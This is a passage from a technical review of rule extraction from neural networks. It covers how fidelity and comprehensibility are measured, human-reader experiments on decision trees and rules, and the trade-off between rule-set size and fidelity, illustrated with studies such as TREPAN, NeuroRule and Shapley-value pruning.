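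In one example from drug research, a network with five hidden layers predicted whether a molecule would inhibit an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. One leaf of the extracted tree predicts "no inhibition" for molecules with a LogP, a solubility measure, of at most 1.2, and its estimated fidelity is between 96% and 100%. Another leaf has an interval from 45% to 66%, and the researchers label it "indecisive". A chemist can rely on the first leaf as a description of the network and should ignore the second, but a single fidelity figure for the whole tree would not show this difference.

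Johansson and colleagues overstate this, however, when they write that a user would always know exactly how well the tree approximates the network "for every instance". Each interval describes a group of inputs to which the tree gives similar scores. If the network treats a small subgroup differently, the tree could fail to match the network on every input in that subgroup while the interval remains correct for the whole group.

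### Scores as well as labels

Most classifiers produce a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Two payments with fraud scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, but a bank might review the first and block the second. Rules that give both a score of 0.9 have perfect fidelity on labels but would mislead anyone who wanted to know how confident the network was.

A common measure for comparing scores is Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*. It equals 1 whenever one set of scores is a rising straight-line function of the other, so it ignores differences in scale. If the network gives three payments scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the rules give them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, *r* is 1 even though the rules' first and last scores are much closer to 0.5. The average absolute error would show this difference.

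### Matching outputs and matching the inner workings

All of these measures compare outputs. Bonasera and Carrizosa call this external fidelity and distinguish it from internal fidelity, which is how well the rules reflect the way the original model reaches its decisions. A common test of internal fidelity ranks the input features by importance in both models and compares the rankings. This is fairly crude, since two models can rely on the same features but combine them differently.

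Bonasera and Carrizosa study random forests, which consist of many decision trees that vote, so they can look for the rules' conditions in the trees. They count a tree as represented if at least one of its conditions appears in the extracted rules. On 14 two-class data sets, they extracted up to four rules from forests of 500 small trees. SIRUS, an existing method, came closest to the forests' outputs, disagreeing on 5.4% of cases, but its rules represented only 6.4% of the trees. Bonasera and Carrizosa's own method disagreed on 10.7% of cases and represented 35.5% of the trees.

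SIRUS imitated the forest's outputs best but scored low on representing its inner workings. I would be cautious about concluding that it represents them poorly, because a condition only counts if it has the same threshold. If a tree tests whether a value is at most 57.95, a rule with a threshold of 57.97 doesn't count as representing that test, though the two will almost always agree. SIRUS restricts the thresholds its rules can use, which may partly explain its low score. It also had the best score on another internal measure, the overlap between the features in the rules and the most important features in the forest.

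Researchers can change or disable part of a neural network and check whether the effect matches the rules' predictions, since the network doesn't contain conditions to count.

### Four tests on tabular foundation models

The study by Biloš and colleagues combines most of these measures. It covers three families of tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2, TabICL and Mitra, which have similar accuracy but different designs. These large pretrained networks take an entire table as a single input, with labels for some rows, and predict the labels of the others without further training.

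The researchers looked for a simple rule that would reproduce each family's predictions. TabPFNv2 and Mitra seem to use a weighted vote. At a late layer, the network assigns each labeled row an attention weight, which controls how much information from that row reaches the unlabeled row. The rule adds up the weights for each class and uses the totals as probabilities. For TabICL, the rule averages the network's internal representations of the labeled rows in each class to form a "prototype", then picks the class whose prototype is closest to the unlabeled row.

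These rules are much shorter than a typical extracted rule set, but they take the network's internal activations as input, so they leave most of the network's computation unexplained.

Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it passes four tests:

1. **Shape of the outputs.** The rule's probabilities correlate with the model's at *r* ≥ 0.85.
2. **Accuracy gap.** The rule's accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
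3. **Agreement on labels.** Kappa is at least 0.8 on held-out cases. This excludes a rule that reaches the right accuracy by getting different cases right.
4. **Survival under intervention.** The rule still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. This is meant to exclude rules that depend on other parts of the network without mentioning them.

They describe the thresholds as conventional. These are their verdicts:

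| Model and task | Rule | Correlation | Accuracy gap | Kappa | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, 2 to 8 classes | Vote | Pass (0.88 to 0.93) | Pass (2 points) | Pass | Pass |
| TabPFNv2, 10 classes | Vote | Fail (0.71 to 0.76) | Borderline | Borderline | Pass |
| TabPFNv2, numerical outputs | Vote | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Pass |
| TabICL, classes | Prototype | Pass | Pass (1 point) | Pass | Pass |
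| TabICLv2, numerical outputs | Prototype | Fail | Fail | Not applicable | Pass |
| Mitra, classes | Vote | Pass (0.89) | Borderline (4.5 points) | Pass | Pass |

Some of these verdicts are generous. The researchers acknowledge that Mitra's gap of 4.5 points exceeds their limit. Over all 49 data sets, however, the vote is 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2, a larger gap than Mitra's. TabPFNv2 passes only because they assess the ten-class problems separately. They also report that 40 of the 49 data sets meet the "joint criterion" for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2, but these counts use only the first two tests. With stricter limits (*r* ≥ 0.90 and a gap of at most one point), the counts fall to 32 and 38.

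The fourth test calls for preserving the component that the rule names and disabling the others, but the researchers disabled the named component, the vote. They gave every labeled row the same attention weight at the layer where the vote takes place, and TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what one would get by always predicting the most common class. The experiment shows that the model needs the vote, but the vote may not be enough by itself, since accuracy fell just as far when the researchers disabled other components, which the rule doesn't mention. They accept that attention at this layer is "necessary but not sufficient", and say that their rules describe input-output behavior and are not claims about internal computation.

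The results for TabICLv2 show how much the choice of measure matters. The prototype rule gives the same label as the model in 92% of cases and is only one point less accurate. But its confidence is off by 46 percentage points on average, compared with four for the model itself. It still passes the first test, presumably because correlation ignores scale. The rule would badly mislead anyone who used it to find the cases where TabICLv2 is unsure.

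The study also contains an example of two models whose outputs mostly match but whose workings differ. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 give the same label on 93% of cases, so each is closer to the other than to its own rule (the vote agrees with TabPFNv2 on 87%). Judged on labels alone, TabICLv2 would be the best available description of TabPFNv2. But the prototype rule, applied to TabPFNv2's internal representations, was 33 points less accurate than the model, and the vote was 40 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

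A rule can also earn support by predicting how a model will fail. If TabPFNv2 relies on a vote among similar rows, then wrong labels on the most central rows should do particular damage. If the models compare distances, replacing each value with its rank in its column should hurt them too. Biloš and colleagues tried both on 24 data sets, with an ordinary neural network for comparison:

| Change to the data | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
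|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on central rows | −3.9 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| Values replaced by ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −4.3 | −7.6 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Both foundation models lost more than the ordinary network, as the rules predict. But XGBoost (last column), a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, lost more than either foundation model from the wrong labels, and almost as much as TabPFNv2 from the ranks. XGBoost uses neither a vote among similar rows nor prototypes, so it is hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that models with such rules are "uniquely sensitive" to these changes.

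## How comprehensibility is measured

The size of a rule set is the usual proxy for comprehensibility because it is easy to measure and compare, whereas testing human readers requires participants, tasks and a way to score their answers. Using size assumes that people understand smaller rule sets better, which experiments only partly support.

### Counting rules, conditions and steps

For a list of rules, the usual counts are the number of rules, the average or maximum number of conditions per rule, and the total number of conditions. For a decision tree, they are the number of leaves, the depth (the number of tests on the longest path) and the average path length (the average number of tests a case passes through before the tree gives its answer). *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists other measures, including the number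 of different features in the rules and the amount of overlap between rules.

Different measures can rank the same two trees differently. Suppose two trees each have four leaves and three tests. One is balanced, so every case passes through two tests. The other is lopsided, with leaves after one, two, three and three tests. The lopsided tree is deeper, and its leaves lie 2.25 tests from the top on average, compared with 2 for the balanced tree. But if 90% of cases reach the nearest leaf, 6% the next one and 4% the last two, an average case passes through only 1.14 tests. Schaaf and colleagues equate this average path length with the average number of conditions per rule, which is right for the balanced tree but not for the lopsided one.

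Path length also grows much more slowly than the tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests for any one case.

### Equal counts, unequal difficulty

Suppose a farm keeps only hens, goats and trout. Here are two rule sets for telling them apart:

| Version A | Version B |
|---|---|
| If it has feathers, it is a hen. | If it is not ectothermic and not viviparous, it is a hen. |
| If it has hair, it is a goat. | Otherwise, if it is not ectothermic, it is a goat. |
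| If it has fins, it is a trout. | Otherwise, it is a trout. |

(Ectothermic animals take their body heat from their surroundings, and viviparous ones bear live young.) Both versions have three rules and three conditions, and both identify every animal correctly. Version B uses fewer features, but its second rule is wrong when read alone, because hens aren't ectothermic either. The reader has to remember that the first rule didn't apply, which means the animal must be viviparous. If every rule had to stand alone, version B would need five conditions, so "otherwise" stands in for two of them. Without that word, the first two rules would overlap and give two answers for a hen.

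Version B is harder because of its order, negations and vocabulary, and there is some evidence on each. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people read unordered if-then rules faster and more accurately than lists linked by "else".

The evidence on negation and vocabulary comes from Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They asked 69 computing researchers, staff and students 98 questions about small decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and fish, and 52 respondents answered every question. In one task, respondents checked whether a tree agreed with a statement. Negated statements took longer to check and led to more mistakes, and negation had a larger effect than adding leaves or levels to the tree. The negations were in the statements rather than the trees,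 but Piltaver and colleagues advise against using them in rules too.

In another task, respondents compared two trees side by side on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they preferred meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54 points, a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.92, and a graphical drawing to a plain-text printout of the same tree by 2.31. Layout therefore mattered more than removing six of the ten leaves, although none of the usual counts measure it. The preference for the drawing may be somewhat inflated, because respondents had already answered dozens of questions about trees drawn in that style.

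### Following a single decision

How much a rule set's size matters also depends on what the reader is trying to do. People may call a rule set comprehensible because they can follow one of its decisions, predict what the system will do with a new input, or grasp how the system behaves as a whole. A loan applicant may understand why the bank refused their application without knowing how it treats other applicants.

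To follow one decision, a reader needs only the rule that produced it, plus the rules above it if the list is ordered. The relevant measure is the length of that rule or, for a whole tree, the average path length. Piltaver and colleagues tested this by varying the depth of the answer in the tree while keeping the number of leaves the same. In 13 of 18 comparisons, respondents took significantly longer to classify an animal when the answer was deeper. Extra leaves also slowed them down, but less consistently, and not when the answer was near the top of the tree.

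Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, looked more closely at what slows readers down. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them among six experiments. After they excluded people who failed the practice questions, between 52 and 70 remained in each. Participants read rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, a subject nobody knew anything about beforehand. One rule recommended dairy products or vegetables to a calm alien, or to a grumpy one when it was raining.

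Participants could see the rules on the screen while they chose a suitable recommendation themselves (simulation), checked whether a given recommendation was suitable (verification), or judged whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change whether it was suitable (a counterfactual question). The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

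| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| New concepts defined on separate lines | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A "new concept" is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Lage and colleagues either wrote it out each time or gave it a name and a definition on a separate line. They had expected names to help, but participants were faster with the longer lines that spelled everything out. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. This is awkward for methods that try to keep rules from overlapping, since Lage and colleagues regard that as equivalent to minimizing repetition. The effects of longer rule sets and longer outcomes were statistically significant for only one of the two subjects.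 (The text names meals, but the reported p-values point to medicines.)

The result for new concepts matters for decompositional extraction, because every rule about a hidden unit defines a concept that other rules use. For example, the three-layer network of "at least 3 of 5" units takes 31 M-of-N rules to describe, and 30 of them define concepts used in another rule. The number 31 therefore probably understates the effort of reading them. Good names might make the rules easier to read, although most hidden units have no obvious name. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and others in which people sometimes applied rules faster when they recognized the intermediate concepts.

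### Predicting the system on new inputs

A tester who wants to predict a network's output has to find the right rule as well as follow it, so the number of rules and the overlap between them should matter more. The most direct way to measure comprehensibility is to give people new cases and count their mistakes.

Muggleton and colleagues (2018) define one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases drawn at random (as explained in Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*). Muggleton and colleagues also recorded how long people spent inspecting a definition, whether they recognized what it meant and how long they took to think of a suitable name for it.

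This definition lets researchers compare rule sets written in different rule languages. If people make fewer mistakes with one M-of-N rule than with ten plain rules, the M-of-N rule is more comprehensible for that task, and no one has to decide how many plain rules it counts as. However, the definition favors trivial rule sets. Nobody could misapply a rule that never flags a payment for fraud, so the score means little unless researchers also report fidelity.

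Fidelity matters for another reason too. The definition counts mistakes in applying the rules, whereas the tester wants to predict the network. Suppose that a reader applies the rules correctly in 95% of cases, that the rules match the network in 90%, and that there are only two possible answers. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the network correctly in

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 86\%$$

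of cases. The second term covers cases where the reader's slip happens to cancel out the rules' error. A longer rule set might raise the 90% but lower the 95%, so neither figure alone shows which rule set would serve the tester better.

The format of the rules can also affect how many mistakes people make. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared binary trees, if-then rules, oblique rules and decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience with any of the formats. They had to classify cases, check statements against a model and decide whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats, and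 most found the tables easiest to use.

Huysmans and colleagues also found that people made more mistakes, answered more slowly and were less confident with larger models, although Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. This supports using size to measure comprehensibility when the format stays the same. But the same rules can often be written as either a table or a list without changing their fidelity, so comprehensibility depends partly on presentation. The ranking of formats may also depend on the task. Lage and colleagues mention an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games.

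In the alien experiments, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. By Muggleton's definition, there is therefore no evidence that any of those rule sets was more comprehensible than another, even though participants took over 20 seconds longer to answer when the rules had five new concepts instead of one. Lage and colleagues suggest that they found no significant effect on accuracy because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. They had also excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, so the sample contained few people likely to make mistakes. They cite an experiment on house prices in which longer explanations made it harder for people to simulate a model's predictions accurately.

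The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, while lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added only about nine seconds. People also answered counterfactual questions less accurately. Someone who can work out what a system will do with one input may therefore still struggle to say how changing that input would affect the answer, which is often what a rejected loan applicant wants to know.

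### Grasping the whole

Grasping how a system behaves as a whole is the hardest of these abilities to test, and philosophers disagree about what it involves. Piltaver and colleagues came closest to testing it with their "discover" task. Respondents had to compare branches of the tree to find a rare property of some class, such as flightlessness among birds. They answered 73% of these questions correctly, compared with 98% when they only had to classify an animal.

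Experience also made a greater difference on the discover questions, where data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. On the classification questions, the experts were right 99% of the time and the students were about two percentage points behind. If the study had used only classification questions, the two groups would have appeared to understand the trees almost equally well.

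For the whole tree, size was a good guide to how difficult people thought it was. When respondents rated 11 trees, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. Piltaver and colleagues also proposed two measures that take the path to each leaf into account, meant to reflect which leaves matter most to the user. The better one reached a correlation of 0.94 when they weighted each leaf by its share of the cases. With only 11 trees, the difference between 0.94 and 0.97 means little, so there is no strong reason to prefer the more complicated measure.

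All 11 trees covered the same subject, were drawn in the same style and had at most 11 leaves. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees, and many extracted rule sets are hundreds of times larger. People rated trees with more leaves as harder, but these ratings were opinions and don't measure how much of a tree anyone could take in.

### Rules that people find convincing

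People can also find longer rules more plausible than shorter ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada which of two rules was more plausible. Learning algorithms produced the rules, which concerned poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and films. The researchers chose these subjects because people could follow them but knew too little about them to judge whether a rule was true. In one pair, a short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while a longer one listed four properties of its gills, stalk, rings and spores.

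Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. They measured the link between rule length and preference with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is positive if people favor longer rules. Tau was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for cities, and close to zero for accidents and films. People did not favor shorter rules on any of the four topics.

Some participants may have misread the word "and". Inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party normally means inviting both groups, so a reader might think that an extra condition makes a rule apply to more cases rather than fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment for mushrooms and cities, adding test questions to exclude people who made this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28. The stricter test also raised the share of applicants who failed from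 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The remaining participants were probably more careful readers in general, which might explain some of the change.

In another experiment, people saw how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. Their preferences correlated with the success rate (tau = 0.24) but not with the number of cases. A fidelity score printed beside each extracted rule could therefore mislead readers. A rule that matched the network on five cases out of five may look better than one that matched it on 950 out of 1,000, although the second score is much more reliable.

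Fürnkranz and colleagues measured whether people would accept a rule as an explanation, so their results don't contradict the finding that longer rules take longer to read. People can reject a rule even if it is easy to apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a 1993 study in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because the rules were too short. Acceptance also doesn't show that a rule is faithful to the network or that its readers have understood it. Lage and colleagues cite research on medical software in which overly detailed explanations increased users' trust but also made them rely on the system too much.

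*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) did find a preference for simplicity, though in solutions to packing problems rather than in rules. Participants compared pairs of equally good solutions and consistently preferred the less complex one on all three of the study's measures of complexity, but only one measure reliably affected how quickly they decided. This fits the alien experiments, where only some kinds of complexity clearly affected speed. Because the study didn't involve rules, it can't confirm the older results on how quickly or accurately people read them.

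### Reading a reported number of rules

The number of rules is most informative when the rule sets being compared have the same rule language, features and layout. The set with fewer rules will then usually seem easier to understand as a whole, and people will probably find the right rule faster. Curves of fidelity against size rely on this kind of comparison.

The number of rules can be almost meaningless when comparing rule sets in different rule languages. The single M-of-N rule for the 21-input unit is obviously easier to read than the 352,716 plain rules, but applying it may mean checking all 21 conditions and counting how many are met. None of the experiments described here tested M-of-N rules.

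A set of rules too large to grasp as a whole can still be comprehensible one decision at a time. NN2Rules can produce thousands of rules, but each one mentions a feature at most once. The income data has nine features, so a person checking one decision has at most nine conditions to read, provided that a computer finds the right rule.

Small differences in size are the hardest to interpret. Cutting a rule set from 12 rules to 8 could make it harder to read if the new version adds negations, an "otherwise" clause or unfamiliar features. Only a test with readers would show whether the shorter version is easier to use, and for which task.

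## Choosing a balance between fidelity and size

For a given network and rule language, the fidelity-size frontier is the highest fidelity that a rule set can reach within each size limit. It never falls as the limit rises, because a limit of ten rules also allows every set of nine or fewer. It can stay flat, or rise steeply at first and slowly later. A rule set below the frontier is a poor choice however the reader weighs fidelity against size, because another set that is no larger is more faithful.

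Craven noted in 1996 that smaller trees can be easier to understand and larger ones more faithful. In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik complained that after nearly a decade of research, rule extraction had made less impact than it should have. They urged researchers to concentrate on several issues that most work had overlooked.

### The frontier for a single unit

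We can work out the whole frontier for a very small network, such as a unit that is on when at least three of its five inputs are true. We assume that all 32 combinations of inputs are equally common. Each rule set is a list of plain rules that turn the unit on, and the answer is "off" if none fires.

With no rules, the answer is always "off", which agrees with the unit on 16 of the 32 input combinations. The single rule "if input 1 is true, the unit is on" agrees on 22, or 68.75%. Ten rules, one for each trio of inputs, agree on all 32. The table shows the highest possible fidelity at each size, and the highest fidelity possible when keeping only some of the ten exact rules.

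| Number of rules | Frontier | Best selection from the ten exact rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| 7 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 9 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The best set of four rules has the conditions "1 and 2", "1 and 3", "2 and 3" and "4 and 5". Any three true inputs include either two of the first three or both of the last two, so at least one rule applies whenever the unit is on. The rules are wrong on four combinations, those in which the only true inputs are the two named in one of the rules. Although no single rule is strictly correct, the four together match the unit better than any five of the exact rules.

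A natural approximation can also fall below the frontier. For example, "at least 2 of the first 3" takes three plain rules and agrees with the unit 81.25% of the time. Two rules with the conditions "1 and 2" and "3 and 4" agree just as often, and three rules with the conditions "1 and 2", "2 and 3" and "4 and 5" agree 84.4% of the time.

In a language with M-of-N rules, the frontier reaches 100% fidelity with a single rule. The frontier also depends on which inputs the tester uses. If each input were true 90% of the time, independently of the others, always answering "on" would give 99.1% fidelity with no conditions.

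The best size on the frontier depends on who or what will apply the rules. Suppose a person misapplies the rule set in 2% of cases for each rule it contains, and these slips are independent of the rules' own errors. The person then predicts the unit correctly 79% of the time with two rules and 83% with six, but only 80% with all ten, even though the full set makes no errors. A computer that applies the rules without slips should use all ten.

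For networks of realistic size, nobody knows the highest fidelity that a rule set of a given size can reach, because finding the shortest rule set is NP-hard. Experiments show only what particular algorithms have achieved, which is a lower limit. Measured fidelity can even fall as rule sets grow, either because the algorithm missed a better set or because it overfitted the extra rules to the inputs it used.

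### Early results with TREPAN

Craven tested TREPAN on networks for six classification tasks, limiting each tree to 31 tests. Because TREPAN adds one test at a time, each run produces a series of trees of increasing size. He kept the tree that agreed best with the network on held-back cases, measured its fidelity on a separate test set, and averaged the results over several divisions of the data.

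| Task | Weights and biases in the network | Tests in the tree | Features mentioned in the tests | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 2,641 | 9.0 | 70.5 | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 267 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 96.0% |
| Stress in English words | 2,342 | 26.2 | 68.8 | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 2,277 | 11.7 | 105.5 | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 10,839 | 9.5 | 26.3 | 89.3% |
| Party of members of Congress | 673 | 11.5 | 29.7 | 96.8% |

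The size of a network poorly predicted the size of the tree extracted from it. For telephone faults, TREPAN imitated the combined vote of 20 networks, with over 10,000 weights and biases in total, and reached 89.3% fidelity with a tree of fewer than ten tests. The promoter networks were about a fifth of that size, but their trees needed slightly more tests to reach the same fidelity.

Trees with similar numbers of tests can also differ greatly in size, because an M-of-N test can mention many features. The promoter and Congress trees have almost the same number of tests, but an average promoter test mentions nine features and an average Congress test fewer than three. Measured by the number of features mentioned, the promoter trees are more than three times as large.

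Craven compared these trees with ones that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's trees averaged 153 tests and were right 90.4% of the time. TREPAN's nine-test trees were right 93.1% of the time and were less than half the size even when measured by number of features. Imitating a network therefore produced smaller, more accurate trees on this task, but not on all six. C4.5's promoter trees were smaller by either measure, though less accurate.

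Each row of the table gives one point for one kind of network, so the table can't show how fidelity changes with size. Craven plotted a full curve for a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. TREPAN had to predict whether the network would forecast a rise or a fall. One test gave a fidelity of nearly 80%, and adding up to 30 more brought no significant improvement.

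Craven at first found this disappointing, but the tree and the network disagreed mostly on days when the network forecast little change. Many of the network's forecasts were close to zero, so very small changes in the inputs switched its answer between "rise" and "fall". The tree matched the larger forecasts better. When Craven simulated trading on the forecasts over the 216 days of the test period, the tree's profits closely followed the network's, so a tree with five tests had captured most of what mattered to a trader.

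Another tree, with only four tests, imitated a network that decides whether an elevator should stop at a floor or keep moving. It agreed with the network in about 90% of situations. Agreement was similar for traffic patterns missing from TREPAN's training data, which covered only passengers going down.

### Searching for short rule sets

TREPAN limits the size of a tree but doesn't minimize it. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for fidelity and brevity together. Its program starts with 100 rule sets and improves them over 200 generations. In each generation it combines parts of existing rule sets and makes random changes, such as moving a threshold, deleting a condition or adding a rule. It scores each rule set by how often the set gives the same answer as the network and how few conditions the set contains. The program favors rule sets that no other set in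 the population beats on both measures. These sets form the Pareto front, which is an estimate of the fidelity-size frontier.

The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on three medical data sets, using cases with typical values (the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data) and keeping the cases with extreme values for a separate test. To see what the second score contributed, they also ran the program with agreement as the only goal. The table shows the average number of conditions in the most accurate rule set from each run.

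| Share of data counted as typical | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, agreement only | 38.6 | 132.4 | 102.9 |
| 80%, agreement and brevity | 1.5 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 90%, agreement only | 73.3 | 75.0 | 101.2 |
| 90%, agreement and brevity | 1.9 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 95%, agreement only | 64.4 | 117.0 | 196.8 |
| 95%, agreement and brevity | 2.5 | 5.1 | 10.1 |

The long and short rule sets differed in accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points, and where the difference was largest, the short sets were more accurate. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the idea of a trade-off between performance and explainability.

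When the program optimized only for agreement with the network, it didn't penalize useless conditions, so the long rule sets were probably much less faithful than the best ones of the same length. Replacing them with short ones shows that the search had been wasteful, but the best rule set with 100 conditions might still be more faithful than the best with ten.

The program also selected rules for agreement with the network, but the published scores measure accuracy. Fidelity can be worked out for one setting, in which 80% of the breast cancer data counted as typical. The networks classified every typical test case correctly, so the rules' accuracy on those cases is also their fidelity, which was 94.7% for both the long and the short rule sets. An average of one and a half conditions was therefore enough to match these networks on about 19 out of 20 typical cases.

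On the extreme cases, the same networks were right only 75.9% of the time, while the short rules were right 92.5% of the time. Given this difference in accuracy, the rules must have disagreed with the networks on at least 16.6% of these cases, so their fidelity was at most 83.4%. The short rules are therefore better for diagnosing unusual patients than for finding out how the networks fail on them.

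The conditions are also more complex than the counts indicate. A condition can compare two features, multiply a feature by a constant or raise it to a power. If several rules fire, their weighted votes determine the answer.

In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the original training data were no longer available and ran the program on randomly generated inputs. Without the score for brevity, fidelity on typical cases fell from 94.7% to 92.7% for the breast cancer networks that made no mistakes on those cases, probably because the rules also had to fit many inputs unlike any real patient's.

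### Pruning with Shapley values

Another approach is to extract a moderately large rule set and then remove the rules that matter least. In *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained a decision tree to imitate a network and turned the tree into a list of rules. They got 14 rules for a breast cancer network and 31 for a diabetes network.

The difficulty is to decide how much each rule contributes, since the effect of removing a rule depends on which others remain. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over all the possibilities. For a rule *i* in a rule set *R*, the Shapley value is

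$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq R \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|R|-|S|-1)!}{|R|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v*(*S*) is the output of the model when it contains only the rules in *S*. Suppose that a model has two rules and gives a patient a score of 0.5 with neither, 0.8 with rule A alone, 0.7 with rule B alone and 0.85 with both. Rule A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.225. Rule B's is 0.125.

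Alsowail, Ho and Mackie compared this method with two others. One removed rules one at a time and in groups and measured the effect on accuracy, which took 469 experiments for the 14 breast cancer rules. The other ranked rules by the importance of the features they use, and included some checks in which rules were removed.

| Rule set | Breast cancer: rules | Accuracy | Diabetes: rules | Accuracy |
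|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full extracted set | 14 | 89% | 31 | 72% |
| Chosen by removal | 11 | 92% | 28 | 73% |
| Chosen by feature importance | 5 | 90% | 11 | 66% |
| Chosen by Shapley value | 4 | 92% | 8 | 73% |

Shapley values gave the smallest rule set for both tasks, and no other set was more accurate. These figures are accuracies too. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it among their measures but don't report it. The breast cancer network was 94% accurate, so the fidelity of its four rules could be from 86% to 98%. The diabetes network was 77% accurate, so the fidelity of its eight rules could be from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 96%.

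The method does not directly select for fidelity, because a rule gets a high Shapley value if it strongly affects the output of the rule-based model, whether or not it moves that output toward the network's answer. To select for fidelity, *v*(*S*) would have to be the agreement between the network and the rules in *S*.

### Training networks that small trees can imitate

All the methods so far extract rules from a fixed network. If fidelity is still too low at a readable size, another option is to train a different network that allows higher fidelity with rules of the same size.

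Ordinary trees need many steps to approximate a unit that adds several inputs together, so Schaaf and colleagues discourage such units during training. Ordinary training minimizes the network's error *E*. Their method minimizes

$$E + \lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^{T} W_l - I \rVert_1$$

where $W_l$ contains the weights of layer *l*, *I* is the identity matrix and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The first penalty pushes weights toward zero, so that each unit depends on only a few inputs. By itself, it could leave many units that depend on the same inputs. The second penalty is small when the weights of different units point in different directions, which encourages the units to cover a range of features. The constants λ₁ and λ_orth control how strong the penalties are.

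For each data set, Schaaf and colleagues looked for the shortest tree that matched the predictive performance of a network trained without penalties. Fidelity improved most on hospital records of 100,000 diabetes patients, rising from 81% to 92%, and to 97% with a slightly different second penalty. On the other six real data sets, gains ranged from zero (for mushrooms, where fidelity was already 98%) to five percentage points. The researchers tried a wide range of penalty strengths to get these results.

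Stronger penalties made the trees shorter and more faithful at the same time:

| Data set | Penalty | Average path length | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survivors | Weak | 7.9 | 91% | 100% |
| | Medium | 4.7 | 93% | 100% |
| | Strong | 2.4 | 98% | 70% |
| Incomes | Weak | 39 | 95% | 92% |
| | Medium | 16 | 98% | 88% |
| | Strong | 1.7 | 100% | 82% |
| Diabetes patients | Weak | 57 | 96% | 87% |
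| | Medium | 16 | 98% | 59% |
| | Strong | 3.9 | 100% | 84% |

This is consistent with the rule that a frontier never falls with size, because each row describes different networks, and the strongly penalized ones are simpler to imitate. A strong enough penalty can also make a network worse at its task. For one of the mushroom networks, the extracted tree tested only whether the mushroom is odorless. Predictive performance in that case was 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Schaaf and colleagues thought the tree too simple to provide much insight.

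The last column shows another cost. For Titanic survivors, consistency across ten training sessions fell from 100% to 70% under the strongest penalty.

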